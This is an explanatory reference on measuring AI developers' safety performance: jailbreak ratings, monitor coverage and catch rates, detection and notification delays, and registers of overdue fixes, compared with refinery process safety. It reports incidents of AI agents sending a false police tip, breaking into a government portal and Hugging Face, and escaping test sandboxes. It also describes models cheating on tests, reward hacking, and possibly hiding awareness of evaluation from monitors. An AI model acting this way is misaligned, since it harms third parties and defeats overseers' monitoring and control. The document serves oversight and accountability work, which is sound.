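The first two dimensions describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the last two how likely people are to find and use it. The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that scores 0 for gain and 3 on everything else totals 9 out of 12, but it gives an attacker nothing new, so it shouldn't be rated high. The Forum says that even a jailbreak that scores zero calls for ordinary fixes.

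These ratings apply to a technique, regardless of how anyone has used it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft says companies should instead judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether somebody gained unauthorized access. A developer can use both approaches. If testers find a jailbreak, it counts as a failed inspection, and the Forum's rating shows how urgent the repair is. If a user has already obtained prohibited help with the jailbreak, it counts as a misuse-safeguard failure, and the consequences matter too.

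Counting by technique also keeps the numbers manageable. According to Kumari, Anthropic tested one set of filters with 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The remaining 440 successful prompts could represent hundreds of different weaknesses or a few shared ones, so the number of techniques is more useful for planning repairs. For blocked requests from real users, a developer could count one demand per account per day, which is similar to counting a safeguard once per run.

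The framework makes trends harder to track because it measures capability gain against the models and tools available at the time. A jailbreak that scores 2 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028. Anthropic's earlier draft of its own framework, published in July 2026, also had a moving baseline. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but the yearly number of high-rated jailbreaks could fall just because attackers have better alternatives. To separate the effect of the moving baseline from other changes, a developer could rate each year's jailbreaks against both the current baseline and the previous year's.

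### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

If a developer's Tier 3 count doubles in a year, its agents may have become more dangerous, it may have run twice as many of them, or its staff and monitors may have become better at noticing problems. CCPS accepts that a rise can be good news and adds that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events may well fall while near-miss reports increase.

Three further figures help to separate the explanations. The number of runs shows how much activity there was. The share of planted violations that monitors catch indicates how good detection is. A fixed test, repeated each year under the same conditions, shows whether the models themselves behave worse. In the invented figures below, the Tier 3 count doubles for a different reason in each of the last three columns:

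| | Last year | More activity | Better detection | More dangerous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 events | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Runs | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planted violations caught, out of 100 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Misbehavior in a fixed test | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the better-detection column, the apparent increase disappears once the developer corrects for missed events. If monitors caught 45% of events last year and found 40, the estimated total is about 40 ÷ 0.45 = 89. This year's estimate is 80 ÷ 0.90, which is also 89. The calculation assumes that monitors catch real violations as often as planted ones, but they may not, because staff can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of. In practice, all three figures will probably change at once, so a developer should expect to estimate the size of each effect rather than find a single cause.

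Developers can also check detection by comparing separate reporting channels. According to AI News, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, along with others that staff would probably have missed. That is encouraging, but the monitor and the employees could both miss the same events. Another check is to run the newest monitor over a sample of last year's records. If it finds twice as many events as the old monitor did, better detection could explain a doubling in this year's count.

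Events that outsiders make public first are also informative, though they don't always mean that monitoring failed. Global News reported that OpenAI officials knew about the agents' posts on the German wiki before outside researchers described them. The company had not disclosed the episode because it did not consider it a security incident. A public Tier 3 count would have given the company a place to report it. A count that depends on staff reports can also fall because people have stopped reporting.

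Outside organizations can supply the fixed test. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Having more customers or more candid staff doesn't raise a developer's rate. But developers can train their models to do well on a public test, and a test of the model alone can't show whether the developer's network filters work.

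A falling count is just as ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in its tests partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behavior and the model had been fairly open about it. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that the model said much less often than its predecessor that it knew it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without saying so. According to The Decoder, METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. Planted violations offer only limited protection against this, because a monitor could catch them all and still miss an agent that hides its actions in a way nobody has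 thought to plant.

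## Measuring the condition of safeguards and the speed of detection

A breach count includes only the breaches that someone found. Suppose one developer's monitor reads 10% of what its agents do and flags half of the breaches it reads, so it has a 5% chance of finding any given breach. If the agents commit ten breaches in a year, the developer has about a 60% chance of finding none of them (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A second developer, whose agents also commit ten breaches but whose monitor reads 90% of activity and flags 90% of the breaches it reads, would find about eight. An outsider comparing the counts would judge the first developer safer, although both developers' agents committed the same number of breaches and the second developer was better placed to stop them.

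Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show the same effect within one company. Fortune (2026) reported that its first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By September, a search of 481 million transcripts had brought the number to four. The review began with hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reported that Anthropic later extended it to tests that use live websites, training environments with internet access and its own staff's use of Claude. The disclosure that followed in October included the false police tip and the visa applications. The tip was already 12 days old when Anthropic published its first three incidents on 30 July.

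### How much activity the developer watches

Two percentages describe coverage. Here an action means one use of a tool by an agent, such as opening a web page or running a command:

logging coverage = (agent actions logged ÷ agent actions taken) × 100%

review coverage = (agent actions reviewed ÷ agent actions taken) × 100%

In a hypothetical month, a developer's agents take 1,000,000 actions. The developer logs 900,000 of them (90% logging coverage), an automated monitor reads 600,000 (60% automated review coverage), and staff read 2,000 (0.2% human review coverage). The two kinds of review need separate figures because a person may understand something that the monitor misses, but staff can't read all the actions.

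To measure the share of agents' actions that it logs, a developer has to get the total number of actions from a source other than the log. Dividing the logged actions by the number of actions in the log always gives 100%. Records of computing time or network traffic can show that agents were running when the log was empty.

Review coverage also needs a time limit, such as seven days. Without one, a developer could reach 100% by scanning a year's records in December, when it is too late to stop most of the problems they reveal.

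A single company-wide percentage can hide an unmonitored area. A developer might review 99% of all activity and still miss every run on an outside evaluator's machines. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the signatories asked Anthropic about this kind of gap, specifically whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments involved in the July incidents and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. They also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity there before 23 July, a question from 10 August that they said Anthropic had not addressed. A developer that kept coverage figures for each environment could use them to answer the questions about logs.

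Misuse safeguards need a similar measure, the share of requests that pass through a working filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in this coverage. Because the filters were off, those chats would have added no blocked requests to a Tier 3 count, which would have made the count look better. At a chemical plant, CCPS's measure of production time with a safety-critical item in a failed state serves the same purpose as the share of filtered requests.

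### How many planted violations the monitor catches

Coverage shows what a monitor reads but not how well it recognizes a violation. To measure that, staff can plant staged violations among the agents' ordinary activity and see how many the monitor flags:

catch rate = (planted violations caught ÷ planted violations) × 100%

Small tests can mislead. A monitor that catches only 75% of violations in the long run would still catch all of them in about one of every 18 tests with ten planted violations. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted violations, its long-run rate plausibly lies between about 83% and 94%. A developer should therefore publish the number of planted violations along with the percentage caught.

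Developers should also split the results by type of violation. If staff plant 95 crude violations and five subtle ones, a monitor can miss every subtle one and still score 95%.

A measure is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if repeated measurements agree. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied both tests to AI safety policies in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), and warned that the limits of adversarial testing can undermine the validity of safety assessments. Catch rates have this weakness. A monitor might score 90% every month, which makes the score reliable, but the score is a poor measure of how well the monitor catches real violations if they look nothing like the planted ones.

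Past incidents are realistic but easy tests for a monitor. Anthropic tried its new checks on the incidents in its October disclosure, and they blocked every one, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). A failure would have been alarming, but the pass is weaker evidence because Anthropic built the checks after it knew about the incidents. New cases written by people who did not build the monitor would be more informative.

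Multiplying review coverage by the catch rate gives roughly the chance that the developer notices a violation. In the invented month above, the automated monitor read 60% of actions. If its catch rate is 80%, the chance is 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. This estimate is too high if violations are more common among unmonitored actions, as they may be if agents can tell which environments have monitoring.

Anthropic says it has put in place "more thorough monitoring" since the incidents. Publishing coverage and catch rates from before and after the change would let outsiders judge how much more thorough the monitoring is.

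### From event to detection to notice

Speed matters because an agent can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, and the people affected can't protect themselves until they know. Two intervals separate the causes of delay:

time to detection = time the developer detected the event − time the event began

time to notification = time of the first notice to those affected − time of detection

Two cases from 2026 have enough published dates for the calculation. In the first, an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July (The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). In the second, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal. Documents tabled in Australia's parliament put the entry at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), and show that OpenAI's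 security team had written up the incident by 12 August (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

| | Philadelphia police tip | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer detected it | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Developer notified those affected | 7 October | 10 September |
| Time to detection | 72 days | At most 54 days |
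| Time to notification | 9 days | At least 29 days |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

The totals are almost the same, but the delays have different causes. About nine-tenths of the Philadelphia delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. In the Medicare case, at least a third of the delay came after OpenAI knew.

OpenAI says it wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reported that the company has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Time to notification should therefore end with the first notice, even if that notice is incomplete. If it ended with the full account, a developer could improve its score by skipping the investigation.

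Press accounts usually give the Medicare total as 84 days. That figure appears to combine the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the interval was about two hours short of 83 days. A one-day difference matters little here but would matter under a 72-hour limit, so a developer should record all times in one time zone.

Sources also differ slightly on the Philadelphia dates. Police say that Anthropic notified them on 7 October and met them the next day (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). @IT dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The White House said on 9 October that Anthropic had contacted it that day about incidents that the company had discovered in late September (The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and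 fake police tip*). A developer should record a separate notification time for each recipient, and the time for those affected matters most because they may still have something to fix.

A notice can go unread after it is sent. OpenAI's email reached a public inbox for security tips at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first looked at it about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the incident only nine days after the email. The agency could have checked its inbox more often, but OpenAI could also have telephoned. A stricter measure would count the time until someone at the affected organization confirms receipt.

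Neither organization noticed the event on its own. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic, and the Australian government said its investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Affected organizations may also lose evidence while they wait. A TechRadar contributor from Mitiga notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. With 90-day logs, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to save their records, and Services Australia about seven. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time 90-day logs would have been gone.

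Live monitoring can be far faster than reviewing records later. When an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, staff knew within about 20 minutes. Anthropic found the police tip, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, only by going back through old records.

Such searches can easily distort average detection times. Suppose a developer finds ten events in a year, taking one day to detect each. If it then searches its archive and finds two more events that are 80 days old, its average rises from one day to about 14, even though the developer now knows about more events. The median stays at one day. A developer could report live detections and archive finds separately, with the median and longest time for each, so that searching the archive doesn't make its live detection look slower.

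Developers also have a financial reason to search for incidents less. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that reporting duties start only once a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. A developer that never searched its archive would save money, have fewer incidents to report and show a short average detection time, but its review coverage would reveal that it hadn't searched.

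### SaferAI's key risk and key control indicators

The measures so far show how well a safeguard works, but not how well it needs to work. Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, published a risk-management framework in 2025 that addresses this question. It borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking, and pairs two kinds of indicator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the method.

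Key risk indicators (KRIs) are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators (KCIs) are measurable proxies for how well the safeguards work. When a KRI reaches its threshold, the matching KCI must meet a threshold too.

In an invented example, the KRI is the number of simulated company networks, out of 20, that a model can break into. The KCI is the catch rate of the monitor that watches it. The company sets these rules in advance:

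| If the model breaks into | The monitor must catch at least |
|---|---|
| 0–4 networks | 80% of planted violations |
| 5–9 networks | 90% |
| 10 or more networks | 98% |

For example, a new model might break into seven networks, when the previous model managed three, while the monitor catches 86% of planted violations. That catch rate was high enough for the previous model, but the new one requires 90%. Under SaferAI's method, if the company can't reach 90%, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

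The British HSG254 guide also pairs indicators, but both indicators in a pair describe the same control. SaferAI's pairs link a control to the danger it must contain. This suits AI models because they become more capable every few months, whereas the flammability of a refinery's gasoline rarely changes.

The numbers are difficult to justify. Under the method, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then use a risk model to show that meeting the KCI threshold keeps the remaining risk below that maximum. It must also include a safety margin, since dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. The invented table doesn't show that 90% is enough. Kasirzadeh raised a similar problem in 2024 with the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, whose numerical thresholds lacked a rigorous justification.

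Stelling and colleagues used the framework to assess the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for "risk analysis and evaluation," which covers how companies set their maximum acceptable risk as well as KRIs and KCIs.

A hypothetical company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% on governance. This is perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries, while methods of analyzing AI risk are still being developed. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for a loss of control over a model tended to describe open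 research problems instead of working safeguards.

Campos is one of the assessors, so a low score partly shows how far a policy departs from a method he helped design. The assessors looked for written commitments and did not judge their quality or check whether companies kept them, so a company with an excellent monitor but a vague policy would score badly.

### Guidelight's grades and the companies' replies

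Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, graded five companies in 2026 on six practices, including how they contain their models, how effective their monitoring is and how much outside review they allow. According to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F.

The two leaders differ much more than their overall grades suggest on one of the practices, having a containment plan. Guidelight defines this as a protocol, prepared in advance, for when a model tries to get around human control. The plan should state which access rights the company will withdraw, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down completely. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI scored highest on readiness for such a case, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on publishing a plan.

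Guidelight worked from public material, so its report could miss unpublished safeguards. Google said the report did not reflect all of its safety measures, but it didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. OpenAI said it had a procedure for restricting access, pausing work and shutting a model down, and that it had already used the procedure. Meta declined to say whether it had an internal plan.

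A low grade for publication doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, so the objection is fair to that extent. But a company that raises it could report how long its last few shutdown drills took, which would show much more than a published plan or an assurance that one exists. Having a shutdown procedure is weak evidence that it will work, since OpenAI's automatic halt failed when it was needed on 20 September.

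Companies also have a legal reason to say little. Inc. Russia reported that Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, believes companies could be sued for unfair advertising if they publish very specific commitments and then break them. Publishing an accurate measurement from last quarter might be safer than making a promise about the next one.

### Choosing a few indicators

A developer could calculate dozens of these percentages without acting on any. For each one it keeps, it should name the barrier being measured, a person responsible for it, a limit, and what happens when the figure passes the limit. The company policies that Stelling and colleagues read were often weak on these points. Under many of them, a company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision.

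The set below is another illustration written for this reference. The limits are starting points that a developer would have to adjust to its own risks:

| Indicator | Barrier | Owner | Limit | Action when the limit is passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions reviewed within seven days | Monitoring of agents | Head of monitoring | Below 95% in any environment | Start no new runs in that environment |
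| Planted violations caught | Monitoring of agents | Head of security testing | Below 90% for any type of violation | Cut agents' internet access until a retest succeeds |
| Requests that pass through a working filter | Misuse filter | Head of product safety | Below 99.9% | Suspend the unfiltered accounts and review their past requests |
| Time to detection | Monitoring and record searches | Head of incident response | More than 7 days for any Tier 1 or Tier 2 event | Search older records from every similar environment |
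| Time to notification | Notification procedure | General counsel | More than 3 days | The chief executive contacts those affected the same day |

The first three are leading indicators, because they can pass their limits before anything goes wrong. The two times are lagging indicators. A seven-day limit would not have helped the Philadelphia police before day 72, when Anthropic found the tip, but it would then have required a wider search. A limit on review coverage could have triggered a warning in July, if tests on live websites were among the environments that nobody was reviewing promptly.

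The person responsible for the catch rate does not run the monitor, because people tend to write tests that their own system can pass. A developer would also want to track the share of safety fixes that are overdue.

The last column of the table is the most disruptive to carry out, because cutting internet access or stopping runs delays research. Managers will find reasons to wait if they debate the action only after a bad result. Anthropic took such a step in October, when it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked. With a limit set beforehand, such as a 90% catch rate for every type of violation, its staff would also know when they could turn the access back on.

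## Tracking overdue safety actions and deferred fixes

A weak safeguard exposed by a test or an incident remains a danger until somebody repairs it, so the process industries count overdue inspections and open safety recommendations. An overdue valve test means nobody knows whether the valve still works, and an open recommendation means a hazard that an expert found may still be there. A company can get these counts from its own records with little effort, and the warning can come years before an accident, as with BP's decision not to connect the Texas City vent to a flare. But the counts include only work that somebody has accepted and given a due date.

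### Chevron Richmond, 2012

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of flammable vapor engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes after the release began. All 19 survived. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

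Sulfur in the hot oil had corroded the pipe wall. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode this way up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and the section that burst had almost none. The refinery took its regular measurements on other sections, which had more silicon and were corroding slowly. Chevron's specialists understood the problem and repeatedly recommended either inspecting every section or replacing the pipe with one made of more resistant steel. The Board counted at least six such recommendations between 2002 and 2011 in a draft of its findings, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

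| Year | What staff found or recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An inspector found corrosion in the section that later burst and asked for new pipe at the 2007 shutdown | Planners refused, because the official measurements showed enough thickness |
| 2006 | A team asked for an inspection of the whole line | The refinery fitted sensors to a small part of it, which did not include that section |
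| 2009 | Chevron's corporate experts advised refineries to inspect every section of such pipes | Refinery staff saw the program as unfunded |
| 2010–11 | Refinery staff asked for new pipe at the 2011 shutdown | Planners refused again |
| March 2012 | A corporate specialist found that the refinery was not following the 2009 advice | He met inspection staff but no senior managers |

The planners' rule was to approve work when measurements showed that a pipe would not last until a later shutdown, but nobody had regular measurements of the sections most at risk. The planners could therefore reject a request for an inspection because they lacked the data it would have produced.

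In 2011, the measurements indicated that the wall would fall below its alert thickness of 0.14 inches before the next shutdown, in 2016. Staff then lowered the alert thickness to 0.10 inches, relying on a calculation that an engineer had made for only a small part of the line. Chevron did not require several people to formally review the change. The pipe met the new limit, so its replacement could wait until 2016.

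Before the fire, Chevron's dashboard had 26 process safety indicators, 12 of which counted overdue items such as inspections, training and fixes after incidents. Managers reviewed the figures every week. Even so, all 26 indicators could have been on target on the morning of the fire, because none covered the corporate experts' advice and the new pipe was never overdue. Planners had first refused the pipe and then scheduled it for 2016.

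After the fire, Chevron inspected 4,600 components in the unit and found four that were corroding faster than the pipe next to them.

### Five measures of late work

An AI developer could track late safety work with the five measures below. They are illustrations written for this reference, although the first is close to CCPS's overdue rate.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share overdue | Open actions past their due date ÷ all open actions |
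| Age of the oldest item | Days since somebody first raised the problem |
| Re-dated items | Open actions whose due date has moved, and how often |
| Deferrals approved from outside | Postponements and refusals approved by someone outside the project ÷ all postponements and refusals |
| Fixes checked for effect | Closed actions for which a later test showed that the weakness was gone ÷ all closed actions |

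An item's age should be counted from the first request, even if a manager refuses it and someone raises it again later. Counted this way, the item for the corroded section at Richmond would have been ten years old when the section burst.

The fourth measure needs a record of refused requests, which many task lists don't keep. After the fire, the Board told Chevron to log every repair or inspection request that planners denied or deferred, with the reason and the person responsible, and to let the employee who made the request take it to higher managers. Chevron built a database for this and had it running at all four of its US refineries by August 2017, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

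The fifth measure is there because a repair can look finished and still fail. OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service because agents had gained administrator rights there, and put it back into use on 6 July 2026. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Early on 8 July, agents got through to an outside website, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. The rebuild did take away the agents' administrator rights for a week. But a register entry closed on 6 July would have shown the repair as complete, and the three failed attempts would have seemed to confirm it.

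It helps if the people doing the work can't close their own items. Chevron, for instance, could not close the Board's recommendations, because closing one took a vote of the Board. But a second *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017) records that the Board closed the recommendation about tracking expert advice after a video presentation by Chevron employees. A presentation can show that a tracking system exists, but it is weaker evidence that Chevron now carries out the advice.

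### A better percentage with nothing serious fixed

In an invented example, 6 of a developer's 40 open safety actions are overdue, or 15%. Over the next month, the developer closes ten easy actions that weren't yet due and gives four of the overdue ones new dates. Now 2 of 30 open actions are overdue, or 6.7%, even though none of the six original problems has been fixed.

The usual way to avoid counting trivial and serious items equally is to weight them by risk. Suppose a low-risk action is worth 1 point, a medium-risk one 3 and a high-risk one 9. If the six late actions are high-risk, the ten easy ones low-risk and the other 24 medium-risk, the list starts with 54 + 10 + 72 = 136 points. No other action falls due during the month.

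| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share overdue | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Share overdue, weighted by risk | 54 of 136 points (40%) | 18 of 126 points (14%) |
| Share past the original due date | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Risk points past the original due date | 54 | 54 |
| Age of the oldest item | 200 days | 230 days |
| Re-dated items | 0 | 4 |
| New dates approved from outside | None needed | 0 of 4 |
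| Closed fixes checked for effect | None closed | 0 of 10 |

Measuring against the original due dates exposes the problem, whereas weighting alone still leaves out the four re-dated items. The late share then rises to 20%, which slightly overstates the decline in performance because the developer has only shortened its list. The total of 54 risk points describes the month best. It would also stay the same if the developer added 20 trivial actions to the list, while the unweighted share would fall further.

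The four new dates might each have a good reason, so the number of re-dated items tells a reviewer which explanations to read.

### What belongs in the register

A register is the list from which a company calculates these figures. The types of item below are another illustration:

| Type of item | Example | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action after an incident | A switch that halts runaway test runs | A drill in which it stops a real run |
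| Finding by an outside tester | A jailbreak that defeats a new filter | The tester tries again, with variations, and fails |
| Unmet security requirement | Too many staff accounts can reach the weights | An access review by another team |
| Report promised with a release | A safety report due on launch day | Publication |
| Dated public commitment | A policy proposal due on 15 December | Publication |
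| Refused or postponed request | A researcher's request to test a monitor | A decision by a senior manager outside the project |

Each entry needs an owner, a risk rating, the date it was first raised, the original due date, and each revised due date with its reason and approver. GovAI has proposed that regulators make developers carry out their planned fixes, which would be hard to enforce without such a record.

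Public commitments are easy to lose track of because companies make them in many places, such as the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic has a web page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, and arranges it by topic because the frameworks overlap. This suits readers who want an overview, but a register needs a separate line and date for each promise.

The register should also include warnings that nobody has been assigned to address yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. If someone had recognized the May observation as high-risk and entered it with a two-week deadline, it would have been about a month overdue when the agents broke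 into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the company's main safety policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what became of the goals that have left the list:

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
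|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March |
| Choose ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported as done on 2 April |
| Finish the first phase of a trial of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Reported as done on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to one set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Reported as done |
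| Complete measures to uphold Claude's constitution, the document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

In late November, Anthropic (2026) listed five open goals, the earliest due on 15 December, so its share of overdue goals was zero. But it had moved one deadline by 138 days and retired another goal 18 days after its target date. The retired goal had called for thorough tests of Anthropic's arguments that its models are aligned, and the company said it had done these tests less extensively than intended.

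Anthropic announced on 2 April and 8 July that it had met goals due on 1 April and 1 July, but it did not say when it finished the work. A register should record the completion date separately from the announcement date.

The jailbreak goal is a good example of checking whether a fix worked. Anthropic said in advance that its automated system had to do at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. In 24 comparisons, the system matched the best human result once and beat it 23 times. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the test it used is public.

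Some open goals will be much harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it withholds some details of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees and the board can read the full version, so they could check how many of the improvements were completed.

### Missed deadlines and rewritten commitments

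Rewriting a promise may make the work no longer late, or no longer due at all, whereas anyone can see that work is late when a developer misses a deadline and leaves the promise unchanged. Chevron staff did something similar in 2011 when they lowered the pipe thickness that would trigger an alert and left the pipe in place.

Anthropic made a small change of this kind in July 2026. It had promised to update its public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If it revised the text internally on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may be one, since an internal draft matters little until a model is trained on it. A register should still log it as a rewrite,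 because it can move the deadline by months.

Version 3.0 of the policy made larger changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some requirements, including a demanding security standard called RAND Security Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI noted that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protections. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence on safety.

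The roadmap's goals are also non-binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new policy as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. That criticism concerns what Anthropic must do before a launch, and meeting the roadmap's goals on time would not answer it.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals because it "simply can't execute" them. Outsiders will struggle to check this, since a company that can't meet a goal may give the same explanation as one that prefers to spend the effort elsewhere. A more practical check is to keep the old wording in the register for a year and report whether the company would have met it. For the dropped pause commitment, the report would state whether the old policy would have required a pause at any point that year.

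A developer can still be right to rewrite a promise. The retired goal included a regular check of training data against the constitution. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped. Continuing just to keep the promise would have used staff time for little benefit.

### The fixes promised after the summer of 2026

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI promises fixes in four areas: the security of its research systems, monitoring, model alignment and incident response. The fixes appear under headings such as "Changes made," but OpenAI describes many as still in development. Most have no completion date, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they are late.

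A few of the promises are specific enough to check. OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop test runs automatically if nobody responded.

Twenty-five days later, the incident of 20 September was an unplanned test of this kind of response. Staff acknowledged the alert in time, but the automatic halt failed. On that evidence, a register should have listed the notification fix as working and the automatic halt as still open.

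Anthropic gave a clearer account of what it had finished. The table summarizes Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

| Fix | Status on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person | In use |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests | Done |
| Correction of faulty settings in test environments | In progress |
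| Controls that keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | In progress |
| Manual review of some high-risk training environments | Unfinished, with those environments paused |
| Independent review by METR | Planned |

Anthropic gave no exact dates for the unfinished items, only "soon" or "the coming weeks." It has since published its assessment of why the models misbehaved. It also says it has added pre-release tests for the same behavior, including a faulty hacking task with no permitted solution. It conceded that finding the most worrying behavior before release remains difficult.

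### When a fix can wait

Postponing a repair can be the safer choice. Many refinery repairs require a shutdown, and restarting a unit is dangerous, as Texas City showed, so minor work can reasonably wait for the next planned shutdown. AI developers face a similar choice when they have too few security engineers. Anthropic said it moved its May deadline to put the resources into a broader security program that would do more good. That is a legitimate reason, and progress on the broader program will show how well the decision worked.

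A deferral is much harder to defend if nobody has measured the weakness. At Richmond, planners treated the lack of bad measurements as evidence that the pipe was sound. A manager who refuses to test a monitor because no incident has shown the need makes the same mistake. A company that defers a fix should also have a temporary safeguard, such as cutting an agent's internet access until engineers have repaired the network filter.

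The person who approves delaying a safety action should not be someone whose launch date depends on the delay. Independent approval takes time, so a developer might require it only for high-risk items.

### Launching or restarting with overdue items

A rule against launching a model with any overdue safety action would be simple, but it would let a late training certificate block a release. It would also encourage managers to re-date everything the week before. A more workable rule, again an illustration, looks at risk and original due dates:

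| Item past its original due date | May the model launch or training resume? |
|---|---|
| High-risk, on a barrier that the model or training run depends on | No, until the fix has passed a test |
| Medium-risk, on such a barrier | Yes, with a temporary safeguard and a new date approved from outside |
| Low-risk, or on an unrelated barrier | Yes |

The first row is strict because the consequences of a launch or a restart can be hard to undo. During the 2011 shutdown at Richmond, workers found that one section of a pipe was so thin that they had to replace it at once. A narrower section of the same line was of the same age and material and carried the same fluid, but Chevron restarted the unit without inspecting all of that section, which later burst.

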